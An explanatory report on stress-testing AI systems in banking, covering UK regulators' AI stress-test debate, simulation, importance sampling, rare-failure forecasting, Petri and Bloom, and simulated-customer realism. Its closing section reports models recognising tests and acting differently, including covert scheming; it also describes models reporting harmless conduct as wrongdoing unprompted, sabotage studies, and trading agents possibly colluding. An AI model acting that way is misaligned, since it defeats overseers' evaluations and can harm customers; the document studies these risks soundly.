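Financial authorities often ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites two in a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She writes that a group of authorities and financial firms has published them so that firms can test themselves against attackers who use new AI technologies. The phrase has no numerical definition, so whoever writes a scenario has to decide what "severe" and "plausible" mean.

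History is the usual starting point. US unemployment rose from 4.4% in 2007 to 10% in October 2009, and from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months in 2020. If the unemployed share of the bank's borrowers grew in proportion, it would rise to about 11% in the first case and about 21% in the second. If error rates within the groups stayed the same, the overall error rate would be 5.3% in the first case and 7.2% in the second. The 20% share from the reverse stress test is therefore severe, but the 2020 rise is a precedent for it.

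The 2020 episode also shows why a scenario needs more than one number. Governments sent people money and lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so far fewer people defaulted than unemployment alone would have suggested. A scenario with 2020's unemployment but no government support would be much harsher. The parts of a scenario also have to be consistent with each other. Unemployment that triples while wages rise quickly would be hard to explain, and managers who find a scenario unbelievable will probably ignore the result.

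A stress test can be too severe to be useful. If 60% of borrowers were unemployed, the error rate would be 15%, and almost any credit model would fail. Such a test could not help the bank choose between two models.

Language-model agents have no comparable history, so the bank needs another basis for deciding how severe the test should be. It can use its own worst software outage, near misses recorded in its complaints, and attacks that a red team has already carried out. It can also run the test at several levels, with lookups failing one time in 20, one time in five and half the time, and report the level at which the agent begins to send money to the wrong people. People can debate which levels are plausible after the test, when they know which ones cause this failure.

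### Who should choose the scenario

The people who built a system know its weaknesses best, but they also benefit if it passes. The bank's modelling team could choose a recession in which the unemployed share reaches only 10%. The error rate would then be 5%, or 6.2% if the model were wrong for 35% of the unemployed, and the model would pass in either case.

A supervisor has less reason to be lenient, and it can compare lenders by giving them all the same scenario. But a common scenario may miss what is unusual about one lender, such as having many borrowers who work for the same employer. Lenders may also tune their models to the recession in the supervisor's scenario and do worse in any other.

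It seems best to divide the work of writing scenarios. An outside body could set one scenario for all lenders, and each bank could add its own from a reverse stress test if someone who did not build the model approves it. For the agent, the provider and the bank would need to work together to write a realistic scenario, because the provider knows how the model tends to fail and the bank knows its customers and payment software.

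### Testing AI systems and testing the financial system

The phrase "AI stress test" has two meanings. The bank's tests check whether an AI system keeps working under adverse conditions. Financial authorities may instead want to know whether banks and markets would withstand trouble that AI causes or makes worse. A 2026 UK debate shows how easily people confuse the two.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to "conduct AI-specific stress testing". The stated purpose was to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI, so the Committee was asking for tests of the financial system. *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*, from the trade site The Paypers, instead described the proposal as a framework for testing AI-driven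 systems that would help firms understand how their automated tools might behave during disruption. A bank that read only this account might have started testing its credit model, which would be worth doing but is not what the Committee recommended.

The authorities' replies appeared on 16 April as the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected the Committee's accusation that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They argued that existing rules already apply to AI. *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), a post on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, lists the FCA's main points. These include a service where firms can experiment with AI and a review of AI's effects on retail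 finance, but no stress test.

The Bank of England's reply, dated 1 April, went further. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI, particularly because nobody knows how quickly its capabilities and use will grow. She did not promise a separate AI stress test. Instead, she described three pieces of work:

- The Bank of England is analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, to make sure that its ordinary stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes.
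- It is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of financial firms.
- It is working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets.

None of these would test the invented bank's credit model. For AI systems inside banks, Breeden pointed to the Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing model risk, which cover every kind of model. In October 2025, the Bank's supervisors met the chief risk officers of large firms to discuss how to apply the principles to AI. The topics she names include independent validation and continuing monitoring, but not stress testing.

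The simulations address *herding*, in which many traders react in the same way at the same time. Suppose 20 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bond, and each fund's AI agent may sell at most 10% of its holding in a day. Buyers can absorb $500 million a day before the price falls sharply. If four agents react to bad news by selling as much as they are allowed, they sell $400 million, which buyers can absorb. If all 20 do so, they sell $2 billion, four times what buyers can absorb. Every agent has stayed within its limit, so each would have passed a stress test that examined it alone.

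In a June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that agents with similar training and data could "amplify volatility in stress" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might also collude (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

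These are warnings about what could happen, and the authorities are still building the tools to study it. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The BIS, which central banks own, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Researchers will compare the language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions, and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike. The comparison matters because simple trading rules can also cause herding, and a simulation with language models alone could not show whether they make it worse. The project's summary sheet says it also aims to examine whether the agents amplify a market stress and to explore ways of changing their behaviour. Breeden suggests doing this by building public policy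 goals into what the agents try to achieve.

Project Logos has scenarios and measured outcomes, but its published aims include no limit that the agents must stay within and no action to take if they exceed one. It is therefore an experiment rather than a stress test. That is reasonable, since nobody yet knows how much herding to expect from such agents or how much would be dangerous.

By the autumn, the plans for cyber incidents were more definite than those for markets. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reported that AI was one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, which tests how banks, investors and markets affect one another. Unnamed sources said the Bank was also considering other subjects and had not made a decision. The current exercise, on private markets, includes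 a fall in AI companies' value as part of a deep global recession. AI is a cause of the economic shock in this scenario, and the exercise does not depend on whether any firm's own AI system works.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on 26 November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to the disruption and restore their services. A separate exercise, planned for December 2026, will cover how the authorities would coordinate during several such incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two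 years.

The Financial Policy Committee also returned to herding in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended, though firms still make only limited use of them in the functions that matter most to the financial system. In an October survey, 46% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The invented bank, whose agent makes payments for customers, would probably be among the 46%. It could do well in the 2027 cyber test and still not know how often its agent would pay the wrong person when the account lookup fails.

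## Using simulation to find rare failures

The bank can run its agent against simulated customers to learn how often the agent pays the wrong person. The bank can make account lookups fail as often as it likes without risking anyone's money. Simulation also supplies the labels that real conversations lack, because the bank writes the simulated customer's instructions and so knows in advance who should get the money.

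### The parts of a simulator

A simulator for testing an AI system has four parts, shown here for a self-driving car and for the bank's agent.

| Part | Driving simulator | Simulator for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Roads, weather, sensor errors | A copy of the account database and payment software, with invented accounts |
| Other actors | Pedestrians and other cars | A language model that plays the customer |
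| System under test | The driving software | The agent, with its usual instructions and tools |
| Failure rule | A collision or near miss | Money reaches anyone but the intended recipient |

A driving simulator can describe nearly everything that matters with numbers such as positions and speeds. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples of failures, and software can detect both by measuring a distance. Engineers can also film real pedestrians to estimate how often one steps into the road.

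Testers have a language model play the bank customer because no formula predicts what a customer will type next. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) does this for τ-bench, a family of customer-service benchmarks from the AI company Sierra. Its 97 banking tasks include replacing lost cards and disputing transactions, and the agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents. Fixed rules control the simulated customer at the moments that matter to the test. For example, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The language model improvises the rest of the conversation.

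*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical-support tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to talk the customer through a step instead of doing it itself.

Test conditions can change the result considerably. The latest version of Sierra's benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, includes phone calls with accents, street noise and bad connections. Models without extended reasoning completed about 54% of the tasks by text. Voice agents from three companies completed 31% to 51% with clear sound, and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. A bank that tested its agent only by text would learn little about how it handles phone calls.

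Banks have also begun to test products on AI-generated customers. JPMorgan and U.S. Bank are among those doing so, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026).

### Deciding what counts as a failure

When failures are rare, even a slightly inaccurate failure rule can flag far more good conversations than bad ones. If just one of 100,000 simulated conversations contained a wrong payment, the bank's automated grader would flag about 2,000 good conversations and might miss the bad one.

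Code that checks the database avoids most of this. Shi and colleagues count a task as complete only if the simulated bank's database ends up in the right state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), a benchmark of 555 business tasks, also checks that the agent has left protected records alone.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a language model judge with a simple rule on 2,160 simulated conversations from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. In 11 of them, the agent changed the database when it was not allowed to. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what information it had, and a stronger model passed 6. The rule caught all 11 by checking whether a change was expected and whether one had happened. The gap is large, though it is based on only 11 cases. The rule also works only when the expected changes are known, which is easy to arrange in a simulation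 but often impossible in live use.

The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first version had faults such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks with help from outside auditors. If an agent failed in 1 of every 100,000 scenarios, and the bank's own simulator had the wrong answer for 1 in every 1,000, the simulator would report about 100 times as many failures as really occurred.

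### Why random testing is slow

The simplest test draws scenarios at random, in the proportions the bank expects in real use, and counts failures. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the bank needs enough failure-free runs to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p runs.

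| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed without a failure | Failures at the bank at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 a day |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 a day |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 a day |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 every ten days |

So even after 300,000 runs without an error, the bank could not rule out a rate of nearly one wrong payment a day. Suppose a simulated conversation takes two minutes and costs 10 cents, and the bank runs 100 at a time. The test would take about four days and cost $30,000. The bank could afford that once, but it would have to repeat the test for each level of severity it wanted to try, and whenever the provider changed the model.

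A good agent can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate were 1 in a million, a tenth of the claimed rate, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 runs. A test that allows one failure needs about 474,000 runs.

These figures are for a test that only has to show the failure rate is below a limit. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures, which at a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10 million runs. Repeating a small set of scenarios does not help much. If the bank ran 97 tasks 3,000 times each, it would still know almost nothing about the requests those tasks left out.

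### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more frequent in the test and then correcting for this. Suppose the agent pays the wrong person only when the lookup returns two customers with the same name. The lookup returns duplicate names in 1 conversation in 2,000, and 1 in 50 of those conversations ends in a wrong payment, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000.

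The bank can set the simulator to return two matching names in half of all conversations, 1,000 times as often as in real use. The failure rate in the test rises to 1 in 100, so 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure then counts for only 1/1,000:

estimated failure rate = 100 × (1/1,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

With 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000. Random testing would need 1,000 times as many runs to be equally precise.

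This calculation assumes that all the failures have the same weight, which is true only if the test made every kind of failure 1,000 times more frequent. In general, each failure has its own weight:

weight = how often its conditions occur in real use / how often they occur in the test

For a conversation with two matching names, the weight is (1/2,000) / (1/2) = 1/1,000. For any other conversation, it is (1,999/2,000) / (1/2), or about 2, because the test made ordinary conversations half as common as they really are. If one ordinary conversation also ended in a wrong payment, the estimate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 21 in 100,000.

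If none of the roughly 5,000 ordinary conversations in the test failed, the bank could rule out a failure rate above 60 in 100,000 for such conversations, but not a rate of 5 in 100,000. The precise estimate applies only to failures that involve matching names.

The bank also has to know how common the conditions are. It can count matching names in its own logs. If matching names turned out to occur in 1 conversation in 1,000, the true failure rate would be double the estimate. Measuring how often customers phrase a request in a particular misleading way would be much harder, so importance sampling suits database and software faults better than misleading wording.

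### Adaptive stress testing

The bank can use importance sampling only if it already suspects which conditions cause failures. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for them. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure, and applied it to a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop:

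1. A search program chooses what the surroundings do next, such as how a pedestrian moves.
2. The simulator carries out this choice, and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator reports how likely the choice was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program receives a reward based on both, and learns from it which choices to try next.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal formally:

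maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here, s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the search program's choice, and E is the set of states that count as failures. The probability P keeps the search realistic, because without it the program could cause a collision every time by making a pedestrian leap in front of the car.

The search treats the system under test as a black box, which suits a bank that cannot inspect its provider's model. Lee also describes a version that searches for cases where only one of two systems fails. The bank could use this version after an update to find requests that the new agent gets wrong but the old one handled correctly.

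The result depends on how well the program searches. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a search based on deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning with a neural network) was more efficient than an older method and found failures that were more likely to occur. The most likely failure a search finds may therefore not be the most likely one that exists, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe.

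Nor does the search give the overall failure rate. Suppose it has found two ways for the bank's money to reach a stranger:

| Path to a wrong payment | Probability per conversation |
|---|---|
| Two customers have the same name (1 in 2,000), the agent picks the wrong one (1 in 10), the customer confirms without reading (1 in 5) | 1 in 100,000 |
| The lookup times out (1 in 200), the agent reuses an earlier recipient (1 in 400), the customer confirms without reading (1 in 5) | 1 in 400,000 |

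The search would report the matching names as the most likely cause. But the overall failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of every path to a wrong payment, including paths the search never reached. If there were another 1,000 paths, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, they would add 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, eight times as many as the two paths in the table. The share of the search program's attempts that end in failure doesn't measure the overall rate either, because the program learns to cause failures.

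For the bank's agent, the search program could control events with known frequencies, such as timeouts and matching names, while a language model played the customer. That model could calculate its own probability of writing a given message, which is not the probability that a real customer would write it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures without first observing them. An ordinary test runs each request once and records only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues instead measured each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A request that looks harmless after one run may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that behaviour.

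A few requests account for much of the risk, and the more requests a model receives, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. The method assumes that this growth follows a regular pattern. It converts each request's probability p of causing a failure into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

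Here is an invented example, simplified to two measured points:

| Number of requests | Highest probability expected | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% | 5.18 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 3.89 |

Each tenfold increase in requests reduces −ln p by a quarter, where p is the riskiest request's chance of causing a failure. If these were requests to the bank's agent, the bank could expect the riskiest one on a typical day to have about a 2% chance of causing a failure, although no request in the test had more than a 0.1% chance.

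Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with the real maximum. When they used 900 questions to forecast the maximum across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real one. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

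A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true rate were 1 in 100. About one forecast in seven missed even this margin. Forecasts this imprecise may be enough to decide whether a risk needs more testing, but they would not show that the bank's agent had met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Most of the experiments also measured only the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of failure in general because it takes a single pass through the model. To cover other wordings, the researchers had to sample 100 or 500 answers for each of 10,000 questions. In this smaller experiment, the method correctly predicted in three cases out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

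The bank would have to repeat whole conversations, including tool calls. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, and a scenario with a 0.1% failure probability would still have about a 90% chance of showing no failure in its 100 runs. The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble those in the test. The models, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are old, and nobody tested forecasts for more than about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample.

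### Petri and Bloom

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find some too rare to ever happen in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Both problems apply to Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025 that searches for bad behaviour in language models.

A tester gives Petri's "auditor" model a short written instruction, called a seed. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor must play a user near the start of a manic episode and try to win the target's support for destructive plans. The auditor writes the user's messages and invents tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy. For the bank, a seed might describe a hurried customer who insists that the first account the agent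 finds is the right one.

Rewinding makes the search more effective but distorts any estimate of frequency. If a model gave in on 5% of independent attempts, an auditor with 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. The transcripts were probably more useful than the ranking. Some models given wide powers inside a fictional company tried to report wrongdoing on their own initiative, even when the conduct they reported was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. An agent that misjudged a bank's records in the same way could disclose customers'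 private data.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic handed the tool to the non-profit Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' current version, *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 seeds.

Testers use Petri to look for behaviour that nobody has clearly defined yet, while Bloom, a companion tool that now works with Petri, measures one behaviour that the tester has already described. Bloom works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A model studies the description, writes scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, and plays the user and tools in each one. A judge model then scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share of conversations that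 score 7 or higher.

The researchers applied Bloom to 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging a user's delusions. To check the tool, they instructed models to show ten odd habits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary models showed just as often. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

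The bank still cannot learn from Bloom's percentages how often customers would meet the behaviour, because the scenarios are meant to provoke it. The percentages also depend on which model plays the user. With GPT-5 in that role, one odd habit raised the average score by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points with other models. Each result came from three sets of 100 conversations. Even if none showed the behaviour, the true rate in such scenarios could be nearly 1%, a thousand times the rate the bank cares about.

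### Scores with simulated customers

Agents' scores on τ-bench differ greatly between types of task. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%, so the telecom tasks can hardly distinguish the best models any more. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, so higher scores may be possible.

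The banking tasks are harder. When Shi and colleagues published them in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of them on an average attempt, and at most 13.4% in all four attempts. Even when agents were given the relevant documents, the best result was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, about twice the original best.

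Other benchmarks of business tasks give results in between. The 16 systems that Cao tested completed 64% to 84% of their tasks. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents repeatedly on 507 tasks from areas such as retail, insurance and online banking. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 47.5% on all twenty attempts. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If they had been spread evenly, it would have completed almost none of the tasks all twenty times. The bank could therefore reduce failures by finding the requests its agent handles badly and sending those to staff. Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, completed 57.4% on an average attempt but 17.6% on all twenty, so its failures were less predictable.

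Many of the failed attempts in Guy's tests ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a customer would have had no error message to report. But most failures in these benchmarks are probably less serious than a payment to a stranger, because leaving a task unfinished also counts as a failure. A score of 51% doesn't mean that the bank's agent would send half of its payments to the wrong people.

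### Choosing a tool

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for building and running tests of language models. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of cases, "solvers" that run the model or agent on each case, and "scorers" that judge the result. Inspect can support multi-turn conversations, run an agent's tools on an isolated system, and log each run. The institute made it public in May 2024, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Inspect now comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

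| Tool | What it simulates | What decides failure | What the tester gets | Main limit for rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Events with known probabilities | A rule in the simulator | Likely paths to a failure | No overall failure rate |
| Petri | Users and tools, played by a model | A judge model's scores | Transcripts of worrying behaviour | No failure rate, and results depend on the seeds |
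| Bloom | Users and tools, played by a model | A judge model's score of 7 or higher | Share of provoked conversations with the behaviour | Too few conversations for very low rates |
| τ³-Bench | Customers played by a model, with working databases | Mainly the final state of the database | Share of fixed tasks completed | Few tasks, none with the bank's own software |
| Inspect | Whatever the tester builds | Any scorer the tester chooses | Scores and logs | The tester must supply realistic scenarios |

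τ³-Bench has 375 tasks in four areas, according to Sierra Research's *tau3-bench* (2026). The bank could use them to compare agents before buying one, but it would need its own simulator to estimate wrong payments. It could start with Petri to look for weak points. If the transcripts showed that matching names confused the agent, the bank could count such names in its logs, build a copy of its lookup and payment software in Inspect, and run the 10,000 conversations that importance sampling requires. At 10 cents each they would cost $1,000, and the bank would probably spend far more on building the copy.

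## Whether simulated results hold in real use

Suppose the bank runs its 10,000 simulated conversations and estimates that 1 payment conversation in 100,000 goes wrong. Whether it can act on that number depends on *simulation credibility*, the degree to which evidence supports using a simulator's results for a given decision. Some driving rules already require manufacturers to demonstrate it. The bank has three things to check:

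| Question | A fault the bank might have | How the bank could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the simulator built correctly? | The bank sets lookups to fail one time in five, but a bug makes them fail one time in fifty | Count the failed lookups in the simulator's logs |
| Does it match reality closely enough for this decision? | Simulated customers read every confirmation, and real ones do not | Compare simulated conversations with real ones |
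| Do its scenarios cover the conditions that matter? | No simulated customer has a joint account | Compare the scenarios with complaints and payment records |

A bug-free simulator can still give consistently wrong results if its simulated customers are unrealistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes this point about simulated rain used to test self-driving cars' sensors. Engineers can control the rain and repeat it exactly, but they still have to compare it with real data. The paper cites Daza and colleagues, who argue that the gap between simulation and reality has to be small enough for the task.

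How small the simulator's error must be depends on the decision. Suppose the bank's simulator is accurate to within a factor of ten, and the limit is 1 wrong payment in 10,000. An estimate of 1 in 500 would be enough to reject the agent, because the true rate would be at least 1 in 5,000. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 would be inconclusive, because the true rate could be above or below the limit. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 would only just be enough to accept the agent, because the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

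### Simulated customers and real people

The customer is probably the least realistic part of the bank's simulator. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of τ-bench's simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. They also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models and reached 77.8% with the easiest ones, which means it failed 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulated customers.

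The simulated customers were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Models tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent rarely had to work with incomplete information. When something went wrong, the models often suggested another approach instead of complaining as a person would have.

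Better models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and better instructions did not help much either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviors became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. On the same scale, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others.

The people in this study were also acting and had no money at stake, so real bank customers may be more impatient or more careful. The study used the early version of τ-bench, which had many faulty tasks. Those faults matter less for the comparison between people and models than for the scores themselves, because both did the same tasks.

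Errors in simulated results can also cancel out in an average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was close to that, at 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%.

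Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so repeating the simulated runs would more likely have raised the 60% than lowered it.

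The gap between simulated and real success rates varied by dialect. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, these rates differed from the simulated ones by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between young participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from chance. A bank that tested its agent only on simulated customers could miss that the agent serves some groups worse than others.

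The choice of model to play the customer also affects the results. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If the bank compared two agents using different simulated customers, it could mistake the effect of the customer model for a difference between the agents.

Wrong payments depend most on whether customers read the confirmation. In the bank's example, 1 customer in 5 confirms without reading, which leads to 1 wrong payment in 100,000 conversations. If only 1 simulated customer in 50 did so, the simulated rate would be 1 in a million. More runs would narrow the margin of error around that figure but would not correct it. The bank could instead show 500 volunteers a payment with the wrong recipient. If about 100 confirmed it, the bank could estimate the share of customers who confirm without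 reading to within about 3.5 percentage points and use that estimate in the simulator.

### Simulated and real driving

Engineers who test self-driving cars can compare simulation with reality event by event. *Sim2Val* (2025) rebuilt intersections, curves and stops from an automated vehicle's road tests in a simulator. For each event, the simulator replayed the first 2 seconds of the recording, then let the driving software continue for 8 seconds. The researchers then compared the simulated and real outcomes on measures such as the distance to the nearest road user after 10 seconds. The two correlated so closely that an extra model to translate simulated results into real ones brought no further benefit.

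A high correlation lets a tester combine a few expensive real tests with many cheap simulated ones, much as prediction-powered inference combines human labels with an automated grader's. With unlimited simulated tests, the variance of the estimate shrinks to

1 − ρ²

times its original size, where ρ is the correlation. On nuPlan, a driving benchmark, ρ² between a driving score and the measures used to predict it was 0.57 at intersections and 0.52 near long vehicles. At those values, the cheap results are worth about as much as doubling the number of expensive ones. These figures come from the benchmark, not the road tests.

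The real tests remain necessary because simulated results can correlate with real ones without matching them. A simulator that always reported half the true distance would correlate perfectly with reality. The bank also has a harder problem than the engineers, because every drive has a distance to measure but nearly all conversations end without a wrong payment. The bank would have to compare something more common, such as how often a customer corrects the agent.

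When simulated and real results differ, the tester still has to find out which simulated part caused the difference. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez, 2025) compared four set-ups using a small vehicle with a camera and laser sensors. One was entirely software, one put the real vehicle in simulated surroundings, one mixed real and virtual elements, and one was entirely real. The study tested two kinds of driving software in each. The bank could do something similar by having volunteers talk to the agent while it used the copied payment software. If the results changed when volunteers replaced the simulated customers, the simulated customers would be the likely cause.

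### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also respond to signs that a conversation is a test. Developers train models partly on test-like tasks, so a model may learn to act more carefully when it recognises one. It may also act less carefully if the details suggest that nobody can get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reactions lead to opposite errors. A test may overstate the risk if the model treats its surroundings as fake, and understate it if the model recognises that its conduct is being tested.

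There is experimental evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. OpenAI reports that awareness of tests has already influenced some evaluation results.

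Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made the most direct measurement of how often models can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six kinds of test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its answers.

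A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about it during the test. On tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of other goals, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its conduct was being tested in 27% of runs. It did so in 1% of runs on tests for cheating and in 0.02% of cases in real conversations.

Counting such statements can give a misleading trend. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found such signs in about 26% of coding benchmark problems and under 1% of real conversations.

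In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four other models, all with downloadable weights, scored 0.78 to 0.81 at telling tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. Given one test and one real conversation, they would rate the test as more likely to be a test about four times in five.

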